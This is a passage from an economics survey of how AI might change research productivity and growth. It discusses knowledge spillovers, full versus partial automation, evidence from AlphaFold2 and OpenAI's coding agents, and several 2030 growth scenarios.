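*Hardware and software* leaves these limits out. Growiec and his co-authors assume that raw materials, energy and data are free and unlimited, or at least too cheap and abundant to become a bottleneck, and give solar energy as an example. They leave relaxing this assumption to later research, which lets them focus on whether machines or instructions are scarce. When they apply the same model to the pre-industrial economy, fixed land and human muscle cap output per worker, however much knowledge grows. The model can therefore produce stagnation from scarce hardware, but it rules this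 out after full automation by assuming that people can keep adding machines.

That assumption is hard to reconcile with Growiec's own thermodynamic argument against endless acceleration. If energy efficiency has a limit, constant growth in physical output requires constant growth in energy use, which the Earth cannot supply indefinitely. Unless the economy expanded beyond the Earth, accelerated growth would then have to give way to lasting stagnation. Output by that time could be thousands of times today's.

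## Could AI strengthen or weaken knowledge spillovers?

Economists have built models in which AI strengthens knowledge spillovers and models in which it weakens them. In most growth models, however, the strength of spillovers, φ, is fixed and AI cannot change it. As long as people do some of the essential thinking, φ determines whether growth fades, so AI that raised φ to 1 could turn secular stagnation into steady growth without full automation. That would be a large increase, since the estimate of φ for labour-augmenting knowledge in the United States is about −1.1.

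### A better tool or a stronger spillover?

AI can make researchers more productive without changing φ. In the research equation, R × A^φ, a program that makes every researcher twice as productive doubles R but leaves the exponent the same. The table compares such a gain with a change in φ, starting from φ = 0, growth of 2 percent a year and a constant number of researchers. It assumes that a change in φ does not alter today's research productivity, only how productivity responds to later discoveries.

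| Effect of AI | Growth at first | Growth after 100 years | Knowledge after 100 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 percent | 0.67 percent | 3 |
| Research productivity doubles once | 4 percent | 0.8 percent | 5 |
| φ rises to 0.5 | 2 percent | 1 percent | 4 |
| φ rises to 1 | 2 percent | 2 percent | 7.4 |

After 50 years, the economy with the one-off doubling starts to grow more slowly than the one with φ at 0.5, but it keeps a larger stock of knowledge for 200 years. Even an economy with φ at 1 takes about 63 years to overtake it. A burst of discoveries after AI arrives is therefore weak evidence about whether growth will last.

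A long series of one-off gains could also sustain growth. If φ is −1.1, research productivity would have to rise by 4.2 percent a year, doubling about every 17 years, to keep growth at 2 percent. Under partial automation, AI cannot provide such gains forever, because the research tasks that only people can do eventually limit them.

Besiroglu and colleagues leave φ unchanged and let AI raise the exponent on research capital. They prove that this speeds up growth permanently if the population is growing and the exponent on researchers doesn't fall by more than the exponent on capital rises. With a constant population, long-run growth in their model is zero with or without this change.

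### Search, distant links and lost knowledge

*Industry 4.0* assesses any new technology by whether it allows full automation, strengthens spillovers in research, and slows the loss of old knowledge. More computing power alone, for example from quantum computers, affects none of the three. Growiec thinks AI could bring full automation and stronger spillovers. He credits digital storage, not AI, with slowing the loss of old knowledge.

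Growiec argues that spillovers can grow stronger because digital tools ease the limits of the human brain. Researchers cannot read everything, so they specialise in ever narrower fields and miss connections to distant ones. Digital archives and search engines help them find what others have discovered, and AI can find links between fields that no single person knows well. Growiec accepts that some lines of research run into physical limits, as chip development may, but argues that digital technology doesn't make those limits worse. He concludes that spillovers have probably improved since computers arrived.

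This argument shows that research has become easier, but not that φ has risen. A search engine that saves every researcher an hour a day raises R, but a tool raises φ only if it becomes more useful as knowledge accumulates. Suppose that each doubling of knowledge lowers researchers' productivity by a fifth because they have more to read before they can contribute, which lowers φ by about 0.32. An AI system that could find and explain the relevant work equally well in a literature of any size would remove this burden and raise φ from −1.1 to about −0.8. The gain would be small. With constant research effort, growth that began at 2 percent would fall to 0.71 percent after 50 years instead of 0.65 percent.

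Combining ideas gives AI more scope to strengthen spillovers. A thousand ideas form about 500,000 pairs, and two thousand form about two million, so doubling the stock of ideas roughly quadruples the possible pairs. Most pairs are useless, and people cannot examine them all. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, describe AI as a better way to search such combinations. They expect it to help researchers rather than replace them, and they expect its returns to differ between fields such as data-rich biology and physics, which has few unexplained anomalies to learn from. If the number of good combinations kept pace with the number of possible ones, and AI could find them, φ might rise considerably. Researchers would still need laboratories to test the candidates.

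If Growiec is right that the loss of old knowledge is already close to zero, slowing it further would gain little. There is also reason to be cautious about his claim that digital technology has strengthened spillovers, since research productivity kept falling as the internet and search engines spread during the period that Bloom and his co-authors studied.

### When φ depends on AI

*Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) gives AI its own research equation. In one of its three models, better AI algorithms make ordinary researchers more productive, and ordinary knowledge does the same for AI researchers. Ordinary knowledge and AI algorithms each have a fixed φ. Growth can explode, fade or stay constant, depending on how hard new ideas are to find and whether the population is growing.

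| φ for ordinary knowledge | φ for AI algorithms | Population growth per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.1 | 0.6 | +1 percent | ordinary knowledge grows by 1.6 percent a year, algorithms by 5.2 percent |
| −2.1 | 0.6 | −1 percent | growth fades |
| −2.1 | 1.4 | −1 percent | growth explodes, unless AI progress is very slow at the start |
| 2 | 3 | +1 percent | growth explodes |

In the first row, making algorithms 1 percent better eventually adds 0.26 percent to ordinary knowledge, which improves algorithms by another 0.52 percent. Each round of feedback is about half as large as the one before, so growth would fade if a constant population kept the number of researchers from rising.

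For the second row, Almeida and colleagues report that ordinary knowledge shrinks by 1.6 percent a year and algorithms by 5.2 percent. That cannot happen in their model, because its equations only add knowledge. The equations instead imply that growth falls towards zero, much as in Jones's "Empty Planet".

Another of their models lets AI change φ itself. AI helps people summarise, organise and combine what is already known, so φ for ordinary research depends on how much AI knowledge exists relative to ordinary knowledge:

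φ = ln(c + AI knowledge / ordinary knowledge)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and c is an arbitrary constant. If c is 0, each doubling of the ratio adds 0.69 to φ. Almeida and colleagues use figures from an earlier study that imply a ratio of about 0.025, which would make φ −3.7. AI knowledge would have to grow 40-fold relative to ordinary knowledge to bring φ to 0, and 108-fold to bring it to 1. These calculations only illustrate the formula, since nobody has estimated how φ responds to AI.

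In this model, φ for ordinary research cannot keep rising. If AI knowledge grows faster than ordinary knowledge, φ rises, which speeds up ordinary research until the ratio of AI to ordinary knowledge stops growing. The equations imply that φ eventually settles at its value for AI research, which is 0.86 with the parameters that Almeida and colleagues choose. With a constant population, growth would then still fade, taking a century to fall from 2 percent to about 1.6 percent. Steady growth would require a φ of 1 in AI research, so AI could overcome weak spillovers in ordinary research only if AI research didn't have weak spillovers too.

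Almeida and colleagues conclude that a growth explosion is not imminent and that AI is more likely to bring a short burst of growth, lasting around ten years in one simulation. They treat AI that could fully replace researchers as science fiction and set it aside, so their conclusion applies only to partial automation.

### Who learns from the best experts?

Much of what experts know is tacit, meaning they cannot fully write it down. A junior banker learns which anomalies matter in a company's accounts by working beside someone who can spot them. If AI takes over junior work, this knowledge may spread more slowly.

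Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models an economy in which novices do routine work for an expert, learn everything that expert knows, and become experts themselves. Each of the best experts trains several novices, while the weakest experts cannot afford to hire anyone. The average skill of the next generation therefore rises, and this is the only source of growth. Output per generation is multiplied by

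(number of novices per expert)^θ

where θ is higher if outstanding experts are less rare.

In Ide's numerical example, each working expert trains 1.7 novices and θ is 0.5. If each period lasts ten years, which fits the example's discount rate, output grows by 2.7 percent a year. Machines then take over enough routine tasks to reduce the number of novices per expert to 1.2. Output jumps by 68 percent, because machines do those tasks better and more experts can now afford to run a project. But growth falls to 0.9 percent a year. After 30 years, output is what it would have been without the new machines, and after 50 years it is 30 percent lower.

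Every novice still has a job in this example. The damage occurs because some novices now learn from weaker experts and later pass on less to their own novices. They would pay for a better mentor, but they have no savings and cannot borrow against their skills, because a lender could not repossess them. They can offer only their labour, which automation has made less valuable.

The effect reverses if AI frees enough of the experts' time. Suppose each project needs half as many novices, but the best experts can supervise three times as many projects. They then train 1.5 times as many novices as before, and growth speeds up. Technologies that create new tasks for novices also speed up growth.

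Early data fit the pessimistic case somewhat better. Ide cites one study in which firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9 percent relative to other firms, and another that found a 16 percent relative decline in early-career employment in the most exposed occupations. Research on Denmark found little effect on earnings. The model depends on which experts the affected workers later learned from, and none of this research shows that.

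The model also has no research equation, so in Growiec's terms its slowdown is slower growth in people's skills, not a fall in φ. Ide's result relies on tacit knowledge passing only from person to person. If AI systems could learn it by working with the best experts, firms could copy that knowledge as easily as software, and it would spread faster than through apprenticeship.

### Closer or more distant combinations

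Firms may not combine distant ideas even if doing so becomes easier. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that choose how far apart the ideas they combine should be. Distant combinations succeed less often but bring larger advances and higher profits. A successful firm has a monopoly until a rival makes the next discovery.

AI makes all combinations of ideas easier, especially distant ones, which encourages bolder research. It also helps existing rivals and attracts new ones, so monopolies end sooner. A bold discovery shortens the monopoly of the firm that made it even more, because it opens up opportunities that rivals can use to overtake the firm. Past a certain level of automation, firms may therefore go back to safer projects.

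Whether growth then slows depends on how many discoveries firms make and how much each one adds to knowledge. Ten discoveries a year that each add 0.5 percent give growth of about 5 percent, while twenty that each add 0.2 percent give about 4 percent.

In the main simulation by Bazzichi and colleagues, firms choose the most distant combinations when AI does about 80 percent of research tasks. Beyond that, they become more cautious, but discoveries are so frequent that growth keeps rising. In a second simulation, bold discoveries give rivals more opportunities and new firms enter research more easily. Distance then peaks when AI does 25 percent of the tasks. Growth peaks when AI does about 70 percent of them, then falls. This fall depends on the chosen parameters, so it is a possibility rather than a general prediction.

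Firms in the model are also more cautious than is best for society if a typical discovery raises knowledge by less than 172 percent, as almost any real discovery would. Bazzichi and colleagues suggest that longer-lasting patents could encourage bolder research.

Joshua Gans, whose work they summarise, predicts the opposite order. In his models, modest AI makes it easier to fill gaps in well-understood areas, so scientists become more cautious at first. Only very capable AI leads them to explore, and this exploration can also slow growth because it leaves knowledge more thinly spread.

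In the model by Bazzichi and colleagues, each discovery multiplies the stock of knowledge by the same factor, however large the stock is, which amounts to assuming that φ is 1. Automation changes the steady growth rate in their simulations, but the model cannot show whether automation would make growth fade.

### The erosion of shared knowledge

People often add to shared knowledge while solving their own problems. When a programmer asks about a bug on a public website, for example, others can later find the answer. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) studies what happens when AI gives people the answer privately. People then decide well with less effort, but they also contribute less to shared knowledge.

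A simplified version of the model by Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, shows how the stock of shared knowledge changes:

next year's shared knowledge = (1 − yearly loss) × this year's shared knowledge + contributions from people's effort

If effort permanently halves, the stock of shared general knowledge eventually halves too. It can then fall further, because people with less general knowledge learn less from each hour of effort and so have less reason to make it. Acemoglu and colleagues find that general knowledge can disappear completely if AI advice is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply in response. If AI can generate some general knowledge itself, part of the stock survives.

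Kallel and El Louadi point out that the result depends on how sharply people cut their effort, which nobody has measured. They also object to the main model's assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge, which fits AI that gives advice better than AI that does research. And people might use the time they save to work on harder problems, which could add to shared knowledge.

The best-known evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers. The number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, relative to comparable sites. Kallel and El Louadi note that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis instead of disappearing. But knowledge in a private chat doesn't spill over to strangers unless someone passes it on.

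If nobody added to it, a stock of shared knowledge that went out of date at 5 percent a year would halve in about 14 years, while one that lost half a percent a year would take about 139 years. Growiec's view that knowledge hardly decays any more implies the slower rate for written knowledge. People's understanding can disappear much faster, because every generation has to learn it again.

Better pooling of what people discover always helps in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, but how AI pools it matters. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) find in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* that replacing several specialised AI systems with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one subject.

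AI could also weaken spillovers by producing results that people struggle to check or build on. Almeida and colleagues describe research in which AI gave bioscientists more routine work, such as preparing data and supervising laboratory robots. They also warn of results that nobody can verify, and of programs that seem accurate only because their training data included the test questions. The extra checking would lower R if it took the same time for every result, and would lower φ if it became harder as the stock of AI-made knowledge grew.

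### Evidence from AI-assisted research

Studies of how scientists use AI disagree about whether it broadens or narrows research. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) covers 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who use AI publish 3 times as many papers as those who don't and receive 4.8 times as many citations. But their work clusters in areas with plenty of data and leads to less follow-on engagement, which suggests weaker spillovers. Bazzichi and colleagues estimate that the range of topics narrows by 4.63 percent. Part of the gap between users and non-users may exist because productive scientists adopt new tools sooner.

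Language models seem to widen what researchers read. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), researchers who adopted the models were 11.9 percent more likely to cite books, and they cited newer and less famous work. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) also finds longer and more varied reference lists, but cautions that some of the extra references may have little to do with the argument. A citation shows that an author found a source, which is weaker evidence of a spillover than a discovery that depended on that source.

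AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts protein shapes, allows a cleaner comparison because its predictions were much more useful for some proteins than others. Hill and Stein (2026) find in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to research on other proteins. They find no such shift in early drug development so far. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) also present evidence from AlphaFold2, in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, against the worry that AI narrows what scientists study.

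Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, find that experiments to determine protein structures instead shifted towards proteins close to existing knowledge. For proteins that AlphaFold2 predicted well, the number of new experimental structures rose by 41 percent, and follow-up structures for already studied proteins rose by 64 percent. Hill and Stein, by contrast, find almost no change in the overall rate of such experiments. Both results could be right if laboratories mainly switched from one protein to another. AlphaFold2 may therefore broaden the research that uses protein structures while narrowing the experiments that determine them.

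Innovation Growth Lab (2025) judged that robust evidence of AI's effects on science as a whole was limited, and the newer studies don't estimate φ. They count papers, citations and protein structures, but estimating φ requires knowing how research productivity changes as knowledge accumulates.

Detecting a change in φ across the whole economy will take decades. At 2 percent growth, knowledge increases by only about 10 percent in five years. If AI had raised φ from −1.1 to −0.5 at the start of those five years, researchers would be 6 percent more productive by the end than under the old φ, and any one-off gain from better tools could easily hide the difference. A change would show up much sooner in a fast-moving field. The efficiency of AI algorithms triples in a year, so after one year the same rise in φ would make researchers nearly twice as productive as under the old φ.

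## How close is the economy to full automation, and what growth do economists expect?

The economy is still far from full automation. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) starts from a rough estimate that AI took part in only about 1.4 percent of American work tasks in mid-2026. AI does far more of the work in AI research and mathematics. The paper's scenarios for economic growth in 2030 range from 2.4 to 15.4 percent a year, mainly because they assume that AI spreads at different speeds.

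### What would count as evidence?

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by complexity, meaning how much computing a machine needs to perform them. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises as computers improve. If the complexity of human work has an upper limit, machines eventually reach it and can do every task, but if it has no limit, some tasks always remain for people. The share of automated tasks could rise for decades in either case, so a rising share doesn't show that machines will eventually do them all.

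Suppose the most complex human task needs 1,000 times as much computing as the hardest task that machines can do today. Machines would be able to do it in 20 years if computing doubled every two years, as under Moore's law, or in five years if it doubled every six months, the rate that Korinek and Suh report for the computing used in leading AI systems. If task complexity had no upper limit, the human share of tasks might halve with every tenfold rise in computing. A 1,000-fold rise would then cut that share to an eighth of its starting level, and it would never reach zero.

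Korinek and Suh argue that there is an upper limit because the human brain has finite computing capacity. But they add that a society could reserve some jobs for people, such as judge and priest, even if machines could do them.

Falling wages wouldn't prove that the economy is close to full automation either, because in Korinek and Suh's model wages can collapse before then if machines take over tasks faster than the economy accumulates capital. In one of their simulations, a burst of automation is followed by a long tail of tasks that are harder to automate. Wages collapse, then recover once the capital stock has caught up.

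A business that could keep expanding by adding machines alone, with no person needed for management, repairs or research, would be more direct evidence, but only for one industry.

### How automation speeds up research

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models how much AI can speed up research on a fixed budget. The result depends on the share of tasks that AI can do (γ), how much more work it does per dollar than people (C), and how severe the bottlenecks between tasks are. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, his equation becomes

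speed of research / speed with people alone = 1 / (1 − γ + γ/√C)²

| Share of research tasks AI can do | AI does 10 times as much per dollar | 1,000 times | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1.3 times as fast | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 50 percent | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 90 percent | 6.8 | 61 | 100 |
| 99 percent | 9.6 | 590 | 10,000 |
| 100 percent | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |

The bottom two rows barely differ when AI does ten times as much work per dollar as people. The last 1 percent of human work matters only once AI becomes far cheaper, so a large early gain in research speed is little evidence of whether automation will ever be full.

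A bottleneck could show up earlier in research budgets. Jones shows that when AI improves by 1 percent, research speeds up by 1 percent multiplied by the machines' share of research spending. If AI can do half of the tasks, machines take 50 percent of the budget when they do as much work per dollar as people, 24 percent when they do ten times as much, and 3 percent when they do 1,000 times as much. If the mach​ines' share kept shrinking while AI improved, people would be holding research back. A growing share would suggest that AI was taking over new tasks.

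### AI research at OpenAI

In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents finished research tasks without human help. EconoTimes reports in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) that in October the agents completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

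These success rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so they don't mean that AI does 46 percent of OpenAI's research. OpenAI cautions that researchers may also have changed what they delegate. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

Finishing a task is also much easier than finishing a project. If a project consisted of five successive tasks and agents had a 46 percent chance of completing each one, they would finish the project unaided only 2 percent of the time. At the March rate of 23 percent, they would have finished it 0.06 percent of the time. The ability to complete whole projects can therefore improve very quickly from a low base.

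Spending on agents is rising too. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at customer prices, 62 percent more than in September. At that rate, a researcher would use $600,000 worth over 250 working days. In Benjamin Jones's model, such an increase would be consistent with AI taking over more tasks, but researchers may simply have switched to more expensive models.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team's staff. If 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical, but the implied gain is consistent with METR's survey of technical workers and far below the roughly tenfold gain that Cunningham and colleagues' threshold would have required.

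Better measurements may be hard to get. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude from METR's evaluations of public models that abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

### Why mathematics is easier to automate than laboratory work

AI has advanced furthest in mathematics. OpenAI has announced results on long-standing open problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory. In October 2026 it released 722 manuscripts that solved or made progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The model solved or made progress on about 9 percent of them with little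 human guidance.

A mathematical proof doesn't require a laboratory, and a computer can check it if someone writes it in a suitable language. About 45 percent of the papers came with proofs written this way, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checked mathematics. Fast checking lets a model discard its failures and learn from its successes. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts after a day because of a sign error, whereas an error in a drug trial might take years to discover.

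Benjamin Jones lists the steps in developing a cancer drug. Researchers identify a mutation, work out the structure and function of the protein involved, find a compound that disrupts it, and test the compound in cells, animals and people. AI can help choose the compound, but it cannot make a patient respond to treatment sooner. Suppose AI could do 95 percent of the tasks in proving theorems but only 20 percent of those in developing a drug. By Jones's equation, unlimited AI would make mathematics 400 times as fast and drug development only 1.6 times as fast.

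Fields also differ in which steps AI can improve. Agrawal and colleagues describe AI as strong at design, as with AlphaFold, but see subtler benefits from tools that generate research questions. In the OpenAI project, the questions already existed. The mathematics results are therefore good evidence that machines can do very difficult thinking, but weaker evidence that they can soon run every kind of research.

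### How much of the economy uses AI?

In late 2025, 18 percent of American firms used AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Korinek and colleagues cite. These firms employed 32 percent of workers. By December 2026, the share of firms had risen to about a quarter, and to more than 60 percent in computing and publishing, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026).

Because a firm counts as a user even if it uses AI for very little, Korinek and colleagues estimate the share of tasks done with AI instead. They find that AI is in significant use for 14 percent of work, and assume that people use it 10 percent of the time they do that work. Multiplying the two gives 1.4 percent. The first figure comes from usage of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the second is a judgement based on the Census data, so the true share could easily be twice as high or half as high.

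Older machines do far more tasks than AI does. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that machines of all kinds did 33 percent of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Capital's share of income rose much less, from 35 to 42 percent. In 2023 people earned 58 percent of income while doing about a fifth of the tasks, as one would expect if human work were the bottleneck.

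In these estimates, the human share of tasks shrank by about 1.7 percent a year, halving roughly every 40 years. At that pace, the share would take more than 170 years to fall from 19 to 1 percent. Jones and Tonetti obtained the task shares by asking ChatGPT when each task on a long list was automated, which they call a "heroic measurement". The share of tasks is also a poor guide to how hard the remaining ones are.

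National statistics don't show a clear break from past growth. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output outside farming rose by 2.6 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, and output per hour rose by 2.4 percent, close to its average of 2.2 percent since 1947. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the latest quarter, the fastest since 2020, but the preliminary estimate for that quarter was 3.6 percent.

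Productivity growth has averaged 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019, but much of the period since 2019 came before firms made serious use of AI. The labour share, at 52.7 percent, is the lowest since the series began in 1947. Automation may have contributed, but the share was falling long before today's AI systems existed.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios for 2030

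Korinek and colleagues wrote their scenarios for the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic. The company has a commercial interest in how people see AI's prospects, although the paper presents its authors' own views. They call the scenarios illustrations, not predictions, and assign them no probabilities.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks done with AI | 4 percent | 12 percent | 30 percent |
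| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35 percent | 57 percent | about 120 percent |
| Part of AI use that replaces people instead of assisting them | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6 percent higher | 8.3 percent higher | 32 percent higher |
| Labour share | 59 percent | 56 percent | 45 percent |
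| Unemployment | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |

Starting from 1.4 percent in mid-2026, the share of tasks done with AI would have to double about every 28 months to reach the modest scenario by 2030, every 14 months to reach the substantial one, and every nine to ten months to reach the extreme one. Data on AI use could therefore distinguish between the scenarios fairly soon. GDP is less useful because output differs little between the scenarios before the end of 2027.

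The extreme scenario also requires extraordinary investment. By 2030 the economy has 56 percent more capital than it would have without AI. Capital is normally worth about 3.5 years of GDP in the model, so the extra machines and buildings cost about two years of GDP. Most of that money would have to be spent within three and a half years, which means investing roughly half of GDP every year on top of normal investment. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they let capital grow faster than past saving rates would allow. They argue that investors around the world would finance the computers and that firms could build them within a year or two. Even so, the investment assumption is probably the weakest part of the extreme scenario.

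Faster research adds almost nothing to these growth rates. Even in the extreme scenario, knowledge grows by 2.02 percent a year in 2030 instead of 1.67 percent. The model uses Bloom and colleagues' estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, and physical tasks limit how far AI can speed up research. The model also takes improvements in AI as given, so it doesn't test whether AI systems could improve themselves, which Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes as the probable cause of the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues therefore consider their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound.

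None of the scenarios involves full automation. In the model, AI can do only cognitive work, and robots don't improve. Growth of 15.4 percent is therefore a transitional rate, which would fall once AI had taken over most cognitive work, unless machines could also do physical jobs.

### The case for 4 to 5 percent

Moll and Imas (2026) consider annual growth of 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years (*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*). They expect AI's abilities to keep improving explosively but think output will follow with long delays.

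They suggest asking how much richer people will be in 15 years before guessing a growth rate. To be twice as rich by then, people would need growth of 4.7 percent a year, and to be ten times as rich, 16.6 percent. If growth stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, it would have to average 6.1 percent a year over the next ten to double output by year 15.

Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth requires five conditions to hold together:

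- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- Automated research makes technology advance explosively.

The condition about spending matters because of Baumol's cost disease, in which spending shifts away from whatever machines make cheap. An industry that accounts for 10 percent of spending and grows by 50 percent a year adds 5 percentage points to GDP growth. If its products become so cheap that its share of spending drops to 2 percent, the same growth adds only 1 point.

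The claim that rapid growth requires explosive technological progress is less convincing. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, growth exceeds 15 percent even though research barely speeds up. Rapid automation and investment can produce double-digit growth for a few years, but sustaining it for decades would require more than that.

Moll and Imas have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. They would narrowly lose in the extreme scenario. The bet is a weaker claim than their baseline, because they would still win if growth reached 10 percent.

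### How weak links slow the transition

Jones and Tonetti explain why growth may accelerate very slowly even if all tasks are eventually automated. They use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks, which makes the tasks that people still do a severe bottleneck. If AI had unlimited productivity in cognitive work worth a third of GDP, and nothing else changed, output would rise by less than a fifth.

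In the full model, automation speeds itself up. Higher output pays for more research, new ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks. If machines keep improving as they have across American private business, growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant.

A second version assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Jones and Tonetti regard the two versions as extremes and expect a mixture. Charles Jones also co-wrote the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, which reach high growth sooner because they assume that AI spreads fast instead of deriving its spread from past automation.

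The historical estimates depend heavily on how fast automation advanced. In the main version, which relies on ChatGPT's answers for that speed, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have. If automation actually advanced half as fast as those answers imply, the minimum would fall to 0.1 points, and the past would offer much less support for the idea that moving tasks from people to machines drives growth.

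Critics mostly object to the assumed pace. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) discusses a version of the work in which the fastest scenario reaches 13 percent growth by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then, believing that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the wider dispute to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

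### Speed and destination

Much of the public argument is about timing. Moll and Imas accept that explosive growth is possible under standard growth theory, and they make no claim about 2080 or 2100. Their baseline of 4 to 5 percent growth is therefore compatible with Growiec's forecast of 20 to 30 percent under full automation, if full automation comes later. Bayesian Investor's dispute with Jones is also about timing, and the Anthropic Institute's scenarios end in 2030.

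Disagreements about the destination start with whether some essential task will always need people. Jones and Tonetti compare three possibilities:

| Human share of tasks in the long run | Long-run growth if the population grows by 1 percent a year |
|---|---|
| Reaches zero | explodes |
| Stays at 3 percent | falls to a low rate, set by how fast people improve at their remaining tasks |
| Shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | 19 percent a year at the historical pace of improvement, explosive at the computer industry's pace |

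The 19 percent figure depends on population growth. With a constant population, their formula gives zero long-run growth in the same case, because they set φ at −2 and the feedback from automation is slightly too weak to offset it. Economists who agree about automation could therefore still disagree about stagnation if they expect different rates of population growth.

Full automation leads to explosive growth in Jones and Tonetti's model but to constant growth in Growiec's, because Jones and Tonetti let new ideas improve machines without limit. The speed of AI adoption would not settle that disagreement.

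At the historical pace, it may be impossible to tell the three paths apart from growth statistics for the next 75 years, because the last human tasks matter only once machines have taken over nearly everything else. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, the paths diverge much sooner, and income in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.
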